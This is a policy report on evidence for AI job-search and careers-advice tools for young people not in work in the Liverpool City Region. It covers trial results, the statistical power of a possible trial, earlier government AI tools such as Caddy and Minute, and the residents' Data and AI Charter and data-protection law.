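*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in Denmark that covered all 92,098 people receiving unemployment benefit on 17 March 2019. They had to log in to the public job site every week, so nearly all had the chance to see the advice. Some saw the number of nearby vacancies in their chosen occupations, some saw up to three alternative occupations, some saw both, and the rest saw only general information about the site.

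The researchers also varied how many people in each area got advice. In 10 of Denmark's 98 municipalities nobody did, in 44 about 60% of jobseekers did, and in the other 44 about 90% did. Leaving out the adjustments for background, their equation is

Y = αD + γT + δ(D × T)

Jobseekers who got occupation suggestions worked more hours over the next year than those who did not, but the advantage shrank as more local jobseekers got advice. The estimated advantage was 82.3 − 117.4T hours, where T is the share of local jobseekers who got advice. If half of them get it, the advantage is about 24 hours a year, and at 70% it disappears.

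The researchers also grouped areas by the share of jobseekers who got advice, and found a similar pattern. The figures below show how many more hours people with advice worked in the year than people without it. The average was 779 hours.

| Advice | Under 50% got advice | 50% to 75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative occupations | 76 | 3 | −13 |
| Number of vacancies | 73 | 20 | −6 |
| Both | 52 | 4 | −10 |

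The negative figures are small enough to be chance, so the safest reading is that the benefit disappeared. People with similar profiles received similar suggestions and competed with one another. Jobseekers without advice lost nothing on average and may have gained slightly, perhaps because they faced less competition. But the trial followed only people already on benefits in March 2019. Those who lost their jobs later, or were moving between jobs, could have missed out on jobs without appearing in the results.

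The Swedish trial found very little of this crowding, probably because its system gave each person a different list of vacancies, while the Danish one picked from a short list of common career moves. Behaghel and colleagues designed their system to avoid sending too many people to the same firm. A Liverpool tool should do the same, especially for apprenticeships, where one popular employer could easily receive hundreds of applications for a few places.

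The Danish result also matters for the government's hope of using the tools in other regions. A pilot with a few hundred users could succeed partly because most people competing with them for jobs don't have the tool, and that advantage would disappear if everyone had it.

A tool can be worth using even if it displaces other jobseekers. Belot and colleagues argue that moving a job from someone recently unemployed to someone long out of work can be worthwhile, because the first person will probably find another job quickly. That argument is strong for a 23-year-old who has been NEET for three years, but much weaker if the tool mostly helps confident graduates get ahead of other young people.

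### Trials of language-model career guidance

No trial of language-model career guidance has yet reported whether the guidance gets people into work. According to *Why We Need Better Evidence* in FE News, there is very little evidence on AI career guidance beyond whether a service can run it and whether users accept it.

Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 people to a career coaching chatbot based on the language model Claude Sonnet, a written questionnaire on similar topics, or no support. Two weeks later, they measured participants' progress towards their career goals. The chatbot helped, which the researchers attribute to participants feeling accountable to someone. Two weeks is too short to know whether the effect lasts, and meeting a goal such as updating a CV is only an early step towards getting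 a job.

In another trial, researchers asked American students, and then a national online sample, to spend four days thinking about their careers, either by talking to the language model GPT-4o or by writing in an online journal. Those who talked to the chatbot ended up less committed to their career plans, according to *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026). This could help someone whose plan was unrealistic but harm a young person who had finally settled on a direction. Without later data on what participants did, nobody can tell whether benefit or harm was more common.

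The smaller studies also did not measure employment. *Putting AI into career coaching* (Ebner, Hofer and colleagues, 2026), a study of 82 people, found that a chatbot following a written coaching script reduced negative feelings over three weeks. The JobMate study measured how difficult 24 students found career decisions.

Larger trials with young people are under way. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (2026) describes a trial in which 4,000 young jobseekers get guidance from a person, from AI or from both. The Liverpool partners face a similar choice, although the Kenyan job market is very different. The trial is due to end in July 2027, probably too late for its results to influence the design of a Liverpool tool. *AI-supported Skills Elicitation, Personalized Information, and Youth Unemployment in South Africa* describes a trial that offers unemployed people aged 18 to 35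 a conversation that identifies their skills and helps them write a CV. It was due to end in June 2026, but searches found no results from it.

### Support from people

Trials of human advisers are harder to interpret because advisers usually do several things at once. Britain's New Deal for young unemployed people, for example, required fortnightly meetings with a personal adviser. Belot and colleagues report that earlier researchers found the programme had a significant effect but could not tell whether the advice or the closer monitoring was responsible. The distinction matters for Liverpool because software that passes on advice can't replace the pressure of having to meet an adviser every two weeks.

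In Geneva, counsellors helped long-term unemployed people write applications, find vacancies and contact employers. Belot and colleagues report that the programme raised employment by around 5 percentage points in the first year, about as much as their own software did in Manchester. The effect disappeared in the second year.

Counselling in Geneva cost up to 9,000 Swiss francs per person over the first year. If everyone had stayed for the full year, each additional person in work would have cost about 180,000 francs. By comparison, if a £20,000 web page helped 4% of its 500 users into stable work, each extra stable job would cost £1,000. Software can therefore be much less effective than a counsellor and still be better value. This comparison favours the software, though, because people in the Manchester trial also had caseworkers, and nobody knows whether the suggestions would have worked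 without them.

Help with job search may not be the best use of money for people who have been out of work for a long time. Reviews of many programmes, summarised by Belot and colleagues, found that training and subsidised jobs in private firms worked better for the long-term unemployed than for others, but did not find the same for job-search help. This gives some support to Milburn's proposal to pay employers for taking on young people who have been NEET for six months.

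The newest English evidence comes from Cambridgeshire and Peterborough, which, like Liverpool City Region, is one of the eight Youth Guarantee trailblazers. The Learning and Work Institute's *Cambridgeshire and Peterborough’s Youth Guarantee Trailblazer* (2026) evaluates the scheme's first year, when the Combined Authority paid 30 organisations to provide support ranging from confidence building and mental health help to training. It is a process evaluation, which examines how a service was set up and run, so it cannot show how many of the young people would have found work anyway.

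The scheme supported more than 1,000 young people in its first year through coaching, training, internships and apprenticeships, according to the Cambridgeshire and Peterborough Combined Authority's *£5 Million Youth Trailblazer Funding Extension Secured After Year-One Success*. If that year cost about as much as the £5 million second year, the scheme spent a little under £5,000 on each person. Whether that is good value depends on how many of them got jobs or places because of the support. The mix of services makes it hard to tell whether coaching helped more than an internship.

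Liverpool could avoid this problem in its own trailblazer by giving some young people an adviser and others the same adviser with the new tool. The partners could then see what the tool adds. Comparing the tool with no help would be less useful, because under the government's plans each young person will already have an adviser.

### People who are ill or have stopped looking

Most of the trials provide little evidence about the young people who are hardest to help. The Danish participants were all receiving unemployment benefit, and only about 11% were aged 18 to 25. The Swedish system required users to have recent clicks. Both groups were already looking for jobs, whereas most NEET young people are not.

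The Manchester trial is the main exception. Most of its participants had a disability, and the effect was not substantially different for them. But all the participants had joined an employment programme, and a caseworker typically helped them set up their account. Even so, 43% never searched on the platform. Someone who is too unwell to leave the house and has no caseworker is much less likely to use a job website.

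Around half of NEET young people are not engaging with employment or support services, according to the Learning and Work Institute's *Delivering local solutions to a national challenge*. Suppose services in Liverpool City Region are in touch with 500 of every 1,000 NEET young people and sign up all 500. If 57% of those use the tool, as in Manchester, it has 285 users. If it helps an extra 4% of those users into stable work, that is about 11 of the original 1,000, or about 250 of the roughly 22,000 NEET young people in the region.

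Helping 250 young people would be a very good result for a few engineers. But even under these generous assumptions, it would reduce the number of NEET young people in the region by only about 1%. Getting more people to use the tool would help as much as improving its recommendations, and an outreach worker may be better than an engineer at recruiting users.

None of these trials tested whether software can help ill people with other obstacles, such as getting treatment or persuading an employer to allow shorter shifts.

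### How many people a trial would need

Small effects require large trials. Suppose that 30% of young people would find work without the tool and 35% would with it. The number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.30 and p₂ is 0.35. Using 1.96 limits the chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist to 5%, and using 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,370 people in each group and 2,740 altogether.

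| Employment without the tool | Employment with the tool | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 350 |
| 30% | 35% | 1,370 |
| 30% | 33% | 3,800 |
| 30% | 32% | 8,400 |
| 30% | 31% | 33,000 |

If the effect is half as large, the trial needs roughly four times as many people to detect it. Most of the trials with job outcomes found effects in the lower half of this table. To detect a 1-point effect, the trial would need three times as many NEET young people as the region probably has.

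By the same formula, the Manchester trial would have needed about 940 people in each group to detect a rise from 16% to 21%. It had 502 users with suggestions and 298 without, so its encouraging result could be partly due to chance.

Low use of the tool increases the number of people a trial needs. If the tool raises employment by 5 points among people who use it but only 57% do, the average rise is under 3 points and the trial needs about 4,200 people in each group. The partners could avoid much of this increase by enrolling people only when they first start a search, then showing half of them an ordinary search page.

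A trial of a tool for advisers needs a different design. Advisers can't set aside what they have learned from the tool when they see the next young person, so the partners would have to assign the tool to advisers at random. Young people with the same adviser tend to have similar results, so each additional one adds less information. The usual correction is to multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of young people per adviser and ρ measures how similar their results are. With 30 young people per adviser and an assumed ρ of 0.02, the 1,370 per group becomes about 2,170, which would take 72 advisers per group. The six councils may not have that many.

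Finding 2,740 young people for a jobseekers' tool is possible, since that is about an eighth of the region's estimated total. But it is nearly three times as many as the Cambridgeshire and Peterborough trailblazer supported in its first year, working with 30 organisations.

Time is the bigger obstacle. If the tool were ready by the end of June 2027, and the partners spent three months recruiting people and followed each of them for six months, the last results would arrive in March 2028, after the partnership ends. Other evaluations have taken longer. Ecorys, a research company, evaluated the impact of an earlier programme for young people in England from April 2017 to late 2019, according to its report *Youth Employment Initiative*.

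In a 12-month project, the partners can therefore measure whether young people use the tool, what they apply for and whether they get interviews. The Edinburgh trial shows why they shouldn't treat these measures as a substitute for measuring employment. Within the year, they can start a trial that gives the tool to a randomly chosen half of the young people who sign up and the ordinary service to the rest. Another body could then check both groups' employment records in 2028, if the partners arrange this before the first person signs up.

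## Results from AI tools the UK government has already built

i.AI has run a randomised trial before, on a tool for people who advise the public. The tool is Caddy, an assistant for advisers at Citizens Advice, a network of local charities in England and Wales that gives free help with benefits, debt, housing and similar problems. Caddy is the closest precedent for the Liverpool advisers' tools. Advisers like it and it saves them time, but no published result shows whether the people they advise end up better off.

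### How Caddy finds and checks an answer

Caddy began in a Citizens Advice group that covers Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford, in Greater Manchester. Trainee advisers there used to message a supervisor when a case was too hard for them. As demand grew, supervisors took longer to reply and clients waited longer for help.

With Caddy, the trainee types the question into the office's usual chat software. Caddy searches only GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, then drafts an answer with links, according to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*. A supervisor can edit the draft before approving or rejecting it. The adviser passes the answer on only after approval, in words that suit the client, so the client always deals with a person.

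A language model writes Caddy's drafts. In March 2025 the model was Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, according to SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025). The model is limited to two sources, so Caddy can't help with anything they leave out. In the early pilot, those sources weren't always enough for specialised welfare and debt cases.

Local careers advice would have bigger gaps because college places and apprenticeship vacancies differ from town to town and can disappear within a week, while most benefit rules are the same in Oldham and Wirral.

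Caddy also doesn't read clients' records or predict anything about them. It is a good precedent for a tool that advisers could use to check whether a 17-year-old can keep a benefit while taking a particular course, but a poor one for a tool that combines the records of six councils.

### What the Caddy trial measured

The trial's results come from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. A control group of advisers worked without it. Stanford Law School describes a four-to-six-week pilot in six local offices.

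About 80% of Caddy's drafts were good enough to go to the adviser unchanged, and advisers usually received a checked answer within about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely as the control group to say they felt confident in their advice, and 1.5 times as likely to say they had resolved the client's problem.

Accounts of the time saved differ. Stanford Law School reports that response times fell from ten minutes to four and calls this a 50% cut, although it is 60%. Newsio's *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025), a repost of a Sky News story, reports that the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four, but the length of a call is different from the wait for an answer. Advisers probably got their answers about twice as fast.

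With an 80% approval rate, one draft in five needed changes or was unusable, so the supervisor's check is essential. It is also the slowest part of the process. Some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, which would shorten the queue, and the Citizens Advice team was considering allowing this for experienced advisers. However, the 80% figure comes from a system in which a supervisor read every draft, and supervisors may sometimes have approved wrong answers.

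The findings on confidence and resolved problems are weaker, because advisers reported both themselves. An adviser can be confident but wrong, or believe a benefit problem is solved when the client's claim later fails. i.AI's summary of the trial, *Caddy*, also gives no figures for the control group, so "1.5 times as likely" could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Searches did not find a full report of the trial.

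By September 2026, about 18 months after the six-office trial, more than 40 of the 250 Citizens Advice offices were using Caddy and over 70 more were on a waiting list, according to i.AI's status page, *Building better frontline services*. The aim is to reach every office. i.AI had also planned to pilot Caddy in several government departments, but the page lists Citizens Advice as the only partner.

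The waiting list suggests there is enough demand for Caddy, and a lack of money may be part of what is slowing Caddy's spread. SCVO reported that, as of March 2025, the project had received no direct funding and depended on people giving up their time. If the Liverpool tools spread at the same pace, a tool that worked in one or two councils in late 2027 would not be in ordinary use across several regions before 2029.

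### Tools that i.AI handed over or dropped

Minute, i.AI's best-known tool for councils, records, transcribes and summarises meetings. i.AI says it tested Minute in 22 councils in 2025. The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* gives the number as 25, which may include councils that joined the pilot but did not go on to use the tool.

i.AI no longer offers Minute to new councils or departments. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, which is responsible for councils, is adapting it into a tool called Local Transcribe. The Ministry of Justice took a copy of Minute's code and built Justice Transcribe for probation officers, who supervise people serving sentences in the community. It had 1,000 users in October 2025, and early results showed that it halved the time they spent on notes.

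The government's main claim for Minute was that it saved an hour of administration for every hour-long meeting. Local Government Lawyer's *Councils to use AI for preparing meeting minutes*, published at the start of the council trial, reported that this figure came from early tests on central government officials. Councils will probably save less time, because a social worker's visit to a family is harder to summarise than an official's policy meeting.

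Better evidence on councils comes from a rival product, Magic Notes. Alan Turing Institute researchers Procter and Zhydkov analysed feedback from 91 staff in three English councils. Staff found the tool useful, but some summaries contained errors and assumptions that took time to correct, according to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*. Such errors could matter more in Liverpool if the partners join up their records. If an AI note wrongly recorded that a young man had turned down a college place, every adviser who met him afterwards would see that note.

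Magic Notes was in use at 85 councils when Community Care reported the evaluation, nearly four times the number that tested Minute. A company that sells a product has staff to install it and train people to use it, which i.AI mostly lacks. The unit seems better at building a tool quickly than at supporting it in dozens of organisations, so it has good reason to hand tools over.

i.AI handed over Redbox, an assistant for civil servants, in much the same way. The Department for Business and Trade took i.AI's code, added features for its own staff and ran a trial until March 2025, as described in its *Understanding the evaluation's role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (2025). In each of these cases, a department with its own staff and budget wanted the tool, but the Liverpool tools don't yet have such an owner.

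Medguard is the most useful warning for anyone hoping to use joined-up records to find young people at risk. i.AI set out to build a tool to help pharmacists spot dangerous combinations of medicines in patients' records, but abandoned it because the data was too poor. It instead published a study of how well AI could do the task and what data that would require.

Experts reviewed 277 cases. The AI detected every known prescribing problem, but it raised false alarms for 17% of patients. It identified all the relevant problems and recommended the right action in only 46.9% of cases. i.AI concluded that the AI's medical knowledge was adequate and that it mainly went wrong when reasoning about a patient's circumstances.

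Careers advice depends on circumstances at least as much. A model could easily detect that a 19-year-old has left college and stopped claiming a benefit, yet still recommend a warehouse job when she is caring for her mother. Newer models may reason better about such cases, but only if her records show that she is a carer.

### Measuring staff time and measuring results for citizens

*i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) lists six measures that the unit tracks for every tool:

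- time saved compared with the current process
- accuracy compared with a person doing the same task
- users' satisfaction
- running costs
- number of users or queries
- how many people the tool could eventually reach

None of these six measures covers outcomes for citizens. They are reasonable for a note-taking tool, and i.AI will add others where they seem useful. But a Liverpool tool could do well on all six without getting any more young people into work. An adviser who saves half an hour a day might spend it with young people or on other paperwork.

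i.AI publishes more than many government teams do about how it evaluates its work. It has released a full evaluation report on Consult, its tool for sorting responses to public consultations, covering a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. That work also concerns how officials process information. Consult has no individual client whose life might improve, so even a very good result would tell Liverpool little about helping people into jobs.

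The unit's experience of running trials is more relevant. Some people in its control groups borrowed colleagues' laptops to use the tool under test. This is a good sign for the tool, but it makes the groups more alike and hides some of the tool's effect. i.AI suggests giving the tool to whole teams chosen at random, or giving it to everyone in stages and comparing those who have it with those still waiting.

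Both would suit Liverpool, although assigning whole teams makes a trial less precise. With only six councils, the partners would learn little by giving the tool to three and withholding it from the others, because councils such as Halton and Liverpool differ in too many other ways. It would be better to introduce the tool to smaller teams within each council at different times.

i.AI's tools also change constantly during development, so the version that an evaluation covers may no longer exist by the time the results are ready. One of the unit's solutions is to freeze a copy for the trial while engineers carry on improving another. That would be awkward in a 12-month project, because half the users would spend months with a version that the engineers knew how to improve.

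The Centre for Homelessness Impact is running a randomised trial of a chatbot that gives housing advice and drafts letters to landlords. The trial will measure whether the chatbot reduces the number of cases in which a council owes someone a legal duty because of homelessness.

### Other government AI services for jobseekers

The Liverpool tools will arrive among several national and local services that do similar things.

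| Service | Intended users | Position in early December 2026 | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | Anyone with the GOV.UK app | National launch announced in May 2026 | 90% accuracy; 73% of surveyed users found it useful |
| GOV.UK jobseeker assistant | People entering or returning to work | No launch found | None found |
| Work Hub | Jobseekers and people changing career | Open | None found |
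| Microsoft Copilot at the Department for Work and Pensions | Staff | Trial completed | 19 minutes saved a day |
| Getting Job Ready with AI | Jobseekers in Barnsley | Running | None found |
| AI Career Launchpad | Barnsley residents of all ages | Announced in August 2026 | None found |

The jobseeker assistant overlaps most with Liverpool's plans. The science department chose Anthropic to help build it, and it is supposed to give personal career advice, help people find training and direct them to the right service. It would also remember earlier conversations and let users decide what it keeps. This description comes from Anthropic, and the public has not yet used the assistant. City AM's *Whitehall leans on AI to fix failing public services* reported that a limited release was due in 2026.

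The government's original plan, set out in *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, was even closer to the Liverpool one. It proposed AI that would help young people choose their next step in education and find the best apprenticeship for their circumstances, with a possible national release from late 2027. If both projects keep to their timetables, a national assistant could appear just as the Liverpool partnership ends.

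GOV.UK Chat, a separate and simpler product, answers questions using the government's published guidance. Its developers raised its accuracy from 76% to 90%, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), and 64% of surveyed users were satisfied with it. Its answers go straight to the public, with no supervisor to catch the one in ten that are inaccurate. That may be acceptable for a question about renewing a driving licence, but a wrong answer about whether a course affects someone's benefits could cost them rent money.

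In October 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) combined Jobcentre Plus, which runs jobcentres, and the National Careers Service in England into a new Jobs and Careers Service. Mellor (2026) reported in *Hundreds of outsourced careers staff move in-house to DWP* that about 800 careers staff moved from outside contractors to the department. The new service has a website called Work Hub with tools for jobseekers, according to the National Careers Service's *Service is changing*.

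In *Building a Modern Employment Service* (2026), DWP promises software that matches people to jobs by their skills and available hours, leaving work coaches (jobcentre advisers) more time for conversations. Some of this software is already in use. *DWP launches new Find a Job service for joined-up experience*, from the CDI, the professional body for careers advisers, links to a video review that found problems with both the new job search site and an AI work assistant. The employment minister, Andrew Western, confirmed in UK Parliament's *Jobcentres* (2026) that the service had no approved budget in late October.

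For people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, the new service will also let DWP see what they have done to look for work and whether they are meeting their commitments. If a Liverpool tool passed information to this service, work coaches could avoid repeating questions. But sharing information could also make young people less willing to tell a chatbot that they have stopped applying for jobs, even though an adviser would want to know that.

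The only measured result for DWP's work coaches comes from Microsoft Copilot, a tool for office work. Some coaches use it to personalise their advice to jobseekers, according to a UK government press release. DWP estimated that Copilot saved the staff in its trial an average of 19 minutes a day, mostly on searching for information and writing emails. That is about an hour and a half over a five-day week, enough for several more short appointments if coaches used the time that way. The estimate covers the department's staff in general and doesn't measure whether jobseekers found work sooner.

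The Getting Job Ready with AI pilot in Barnsley, South Yorkshire, teaches jobseekers to use AI to find vacancies, improve their CVs and practise for interviews, rather than building a new tool for them. Jobcentres have referred people to it since September. The pilot is for people who are already comfortable with everyday technology, according to the Cabinet Office's *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work* (2026), so even good results would be weak evidence of how well it would work for those who aren't.

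The other Barnsley scheme, the AI Career Launchpad, is worth more than £400,000 and will offer six months of training with paid work placements. In November the government added four more training projects, which share over £800,000 (Cabinet Office, *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders*, 2026). One of them will work with 100 residents, including young people. An advice tool cannot by itself provide the training these schemes offer or the Launchpad's paid work.

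Barnsley's approach is a useful comparison for Liverpool. A general chatbot can already improve a young person's CV, probably as well as anything a small government team could build in a year. If i.AI's jobseekers' tool mainly offers CV help and interview practice, an afternoon's training in using existing chatbots might be just as good and cheaper.

A local tool would be more valuable if it had information that the national services lack, such as which colleges accept students in February, which employers in St Helens hire people without GCSEs, and whether a bus reaches the workplace in time for an early shift. i.AI could build this as a separate app, or as a source of local information for Work Hub and the GOV.UK assistant. The second option would be less visible to the public, but it would spare young people a choice between three government chatbots and give national bodies a reason to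 maintain the information.

None of these services deals with the people who are hardest to reach. Lizzie Crowley of the CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, welcomed the government's plans for jobseekers but said that face-to-face support remains essential for those furthest from work. Liverpool's tools for advisers probably offer these people more than another chatbot would, and overlap less with existing services.

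### Placing engineers inside local teams

The main argument for putting i.AI's engineers inside the Combined Authority and the councils is that they will quickly learn what advisers need. Caddy's basic design, in which a supervisor checks every draft, came from the local Citizens Advice group that built the first version. i.AI learned early on, by working with enthusiastic councils on *Minute*, that councils need many of the same templates, including one for the official minutes they must publish by law. This overlap is encouraging for a tool meant to work in six councils and then in other regions.

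Engineers working on site can also discover bad data before they have built much on it. They can watch an adviser open a database, see that half the entries in a column are blank, and ask why. An outside team might not notice the gaps until the software produced strange results.

In October 2025 the Government Digital Service tested a similar arrangement by lending AI specialists to one of its AI Exemplars, a group of public-sector AI projects that it tracked and supported. Its review the following March concluded that centrally funded experts could speed up projects and improve how they were evaluated and managed, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister's AI Exemplars*. This is modest support for the Liverpool plan, since the review covered one project and came from the organisation that lent the specialists.

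The main objection is that the software will be hard to maintain once the engineers leave, because they will take with them their knowledge of why it works as it does. Anthropic's engineers are working beside civil servants on the GOV.UK assistant, with the stated aim of enabling the government to maintain it alone. Liverpool needs the same aim and local staff with enough time to learn. The Local Government Association concluded from the Minute pilot that weak digital skills will keep limiting councils' use of AI unless their staff get training.

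Engineers who sit beside local staff may also build what the most enthusiastic staff ask for. An adviser who volunteers to test software is probably more comfortable with it than the colleague who will have to use it later, so the engineers should spend some of their time with advisers who don't want them there.

In April 2025, DWP began work in Wakefield with the council and the West Yorkshire Combined Authority to study how to redesign its jobcentre service. It started testing new technology that September and planned to launch the combined service across England in October 2026, according to the UK government's *Jobs and careers service*. DWP will run whatever the tests produce, so it doesn't need to find a new owner. But a national department is likely to design a service around jobcentres, and many of the young people Liverpool wants to reach never go to one.

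### Why earlier pilots spread slowly

In June, the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reviewed a year of these projects. It found that departments could pilot AI successfully, but expanding beyond a pilot was slow and took a lot of staff and money. Teams had trouble proving a tool's value early, buying what they needed and getting data into a usable state. Several departments were also doing similar work at the same time.

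This is the government's assessment of its own programme, and it omits the number of pilots that spread or failed. It is still believable because the organisation had little reason to exaggerate the difficulties. Caddy's waiting list and Medguard's data problems are also consistent with it.

The government responded by moving towards fewer, larger projects run jointly with departments, and by tackling shared obstacles centrally. Five months later it announced the Liverpool partnership, which looks more like the small local pilots it was moving away from. Ministers could reasonably reply that one region with six councils is big enough to reveal problems that other regions share. That argument would be weaker if i.AI signed separate agreements with many regions and built something different in each. Ten such partnerships would leave the unit with about six staff per region.

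Liverpool is likely to meet the same difficulties, and the partners can check the data first. Before designing a tool to find young people who have lost touch with services, the engineers could take a few hundred anonymised records and count how many contain a recent address, a phone number and a known destination after school.

If most don't, following the Medguard precedent would mean stopping and publishing what is wrong with the data. That would be harder in Liverpool, where a minister and a mayor have already announced the tools.

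## Rules set by residents and by data protection law

The Community Charter on Data and AI, written by residents, and data protection law both apply to the Liverpool tools. The charter gives people a way to opt out but is not legally binding. Organisations that break data protection law can face large fines, but the law often allows public bodies to share people's records without their permission.

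### The Residents' Assembly

The Charter came out of a Residents' Assembly, in which 59 people met for four days in March 2025. The Civic Data Cooperative, a project set up by the Combined Authority and the University of Liverpool, ran the Assembly with funding from the Combined Authority, according to the Cooperative's *Liverpool City Region Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation* (2025).

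The Sortition Foundation, which recruits people by lottery, wrote to 21,000 households and chose at random among those who replied, aiming for a mix that matched the region. *Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation* (Beckett and Fryer-Smith, 2025), an independent evaluation, found that it largely succeeded. The main gap was people who knew least about the subject. Only five people who had never heard of AI responded, and four of them later declined to take part. The Assembly also met on Thursdays and Fridays, which made it hard for students and people in full-time work to attend.

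The organisers asked what trustworthy and beneficial data and AI innovation would look like for the region, and how residents, policymakers and experts should work together to achieve it. Both questions were broad, and the first presupposed that there would be innovation. They did not ask residents whether a council should combine a teenager's records to predict whether she will end up not in education, employment or training (NEET). The Charter is therefore good evidence of the conditions residents would attach to a project like Liverpool's, but weak evidence that they want one.

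Residents spent the first two days learning about AI, partly from the organisations that were expected to sign the Charter, and the other two discussing risks and writing principles. By the last day they had about 80 principles. The chair grouped these and cut them to 22, which residents ranked in a vote. The organisers then edited the results into 11 principles and checked them with residents.

Beckett and Fryer-Smith judged the Assembly very successful, but thought it leaned towards the benefits of AI. The speakers on the first day were positive. On the second day, only half the tables discussed harms in any depth, and controversial uses of AI did not come up until the third. At least one table facilitator encouraged residents to take a positive attitude.

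Residents became much keener on AI over the four days. At the start, 10 of the 36 who gave an opinion (28%) scored its likely effect on society at 8 or more out of 10. At the end, 28 of 45 (62%) did. The evaluators compared this with a national survey from August 2023, in which 25% of the public gave a score that high. The residents therefore started about as enthusiastic as the public and finished far more so, though national opinion may have changed a lot since 2023. The Charter's strictness is more impressive because residents still wanted the right to refuse AI after becoming keener on it.

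Rempel (2026), in *The Community Charter on Data and AI*, analysed recordings of the discussions and found that residents hoped for change but still feared harm, and worried that power imbalances would stop communities from benefiting.

Other local research suggests that health records would be the hardest to justify using. *Public and patient perspectives on non-traditional health data uses*, a report by the local NHS programme Data into Action, found that residents of Cheshire and Merseyside trust the NHS with their health data, but that this trust drops as soon as the data leaves a health setting. Sharing health records with a careers adviser at a council would take them outside that setting.

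Neither the Charter nor a national average can replace the views of 16 to 24-year-olds. They may be more comfortable than their parents with asking a chatbot for careers advice, but more worried about a council keeping a file on them. The Cabinet Office said young people are shaping the design of the Liverpool tools, so the partners can ask them about both.

### The Charter's 11 principles

The table summarises Civic Data Cooperative's *The Liverpool City Region Community Charter on Data and AI* (2025).

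| Principle | What residents want |
|---|---|
| Beneficial | Projects that benefit the region first, and wider society where possible |
| Security | Safe storage and handling of personal data |
| Accountability | A declaration of who is responsible for each project, and a contact for anyone who wants to challenge an algorithm's decision |
| Transparency | A plain-English description of each project in a public register |
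| Inclusivity | Involvement of affected communities throughout a project |
| Privacy | An option to opt out of data sharing and AI use in every case |
| Legality | Compliance with the law as it changes |
| Trustworthy | Published outcomes, and a clear label on projects that use AI |
| Governance | Published risks, and what the project is doing about them |
| Balanced innovation | Retraining where AI costs jobs, care for the environment, and no needless bureaucracy |
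| Oversight | An independent review, including residents, at least every two years |

Some of these rules would require little more than courtesy, but the register could make a real difference. The Civic Data Cooperative's *Liverpool City Region Community Data and AI Charter guide for data professionals* describes reporting in the register as mandatory and provides a form for doing so. The form includes questions about who will benefit, how the project will know that they have benefited, and who will monitor and correct the algorithm once it is in use. The Liverpool partners have not yet publicly answered any of these questions. To fill in the form properly, they would have to choose a measure of success and decide who will look after the tools after i.AI's engineers leave.

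The form also has a question about how people can contest a system's findings, appeal or refuse to take part. But a named contact only helps people who know there is something to contest. A young woman in Halton could learn from a public register that her council uses a risk score, but she would only learn that the score had flagged her if the partners told her.

The opt-out is the most demanding principle. It goes further than the law and conflicts with one of the best uses of joined records, finding people who have lost touch with every service. These people are unlikely to see a notice about opting out, and those who opt out may be the people who trust public bodies least. The partners could meet the principle by writing to people before joining their records and making refusal as easy as replying to a text message. They would then find fewer people, and they should publish how many refused.

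Jobseekers can easily opt out by not using the tool. The partners only need to make sure that people who opt out can still see a human adviser and get the same help.

### What enforces the Charter

The Combined Authority, NHS Cheshire and Merseyside, and the University of Liverpool's Civic Health Innovation Labs originally signed the Charter. The six councils and i.AI were not original signatories. The partners have publicly promised that the whole project will follow the Charter, but a council that did not sign it separately could reasonably be unsure what it has to do.

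The Charter has no regulator and gives nobody a right to sue. A project that fails to report its risks could lose the Charter's stamp of approval. Beckett and Fryer-Smith thought it unlikely that anyone would police the signatories, and saw early signs that some organisations might pick only the parts they liked. One resident was unhappy with the Charter for this reason and thought it unenforceable without tangible targets.

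The Civic Data Cooperative, the body best placed to follow up with the signatories, is also winding down. Its funding ends in 2026, though its mission continues through the Civic Health Innovation Labs and a new health technology zone, according to the University of Liverpool's *Civic Data Cooperative (CDC)*.

Political embarrassment is probably the strongest sanction available. Rotheram signed the agreement with i.AI, and he also backed the Charter as part of his "AI for Good" initiative, according to the University of Liverpool's *Liverpool City Region Community Data and AI Charter*. It would look bad for him if his most prominent AI project ignored the Charter.

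The signing took place on 3 July 2025, so the first two-yearly review is due by July 2027, about halfway through the engineers' work in the councils. If it happens on time, independent reviewers could look at the Liverpool tools while there is still time to change them, and the Combined Authority could commit to that now.

### What public bodies may share

The main data protection law, the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), requires an organisation to have a lawful basis, meaning one of a list of accepted reasons, for anything it does with personal data. Public bodies usually rely on "public task", which means they need the data for a job the law gives them. They tend to avoid consent, because someone who depends on a council for help may not feel free to say no. They also need a legal power to share the data, and those powers depend heavily on the young person's age.

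Councils have the clearest powers over 16- and 17-year-olds. The Education and Skills Act 2008 created the duty to stay in education or training until 18. It also requires councils to promote participation and try to identify those who are not taking part. Schools and colleges must tell the council when a student of this age drops out. A tool that helps a council identify these young people faster would have a firm legal basis.

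The same Act makes councils responsible for services that encourage people aged 13 to 19 to take part in education or training, and provides for schools and the benefits system to supply information for that purpose. These services stop at 20 for most people but continue to 25 for some with special educational needs. The legal route to this information is therefore weakest for many of the young people the tools are meant to find.

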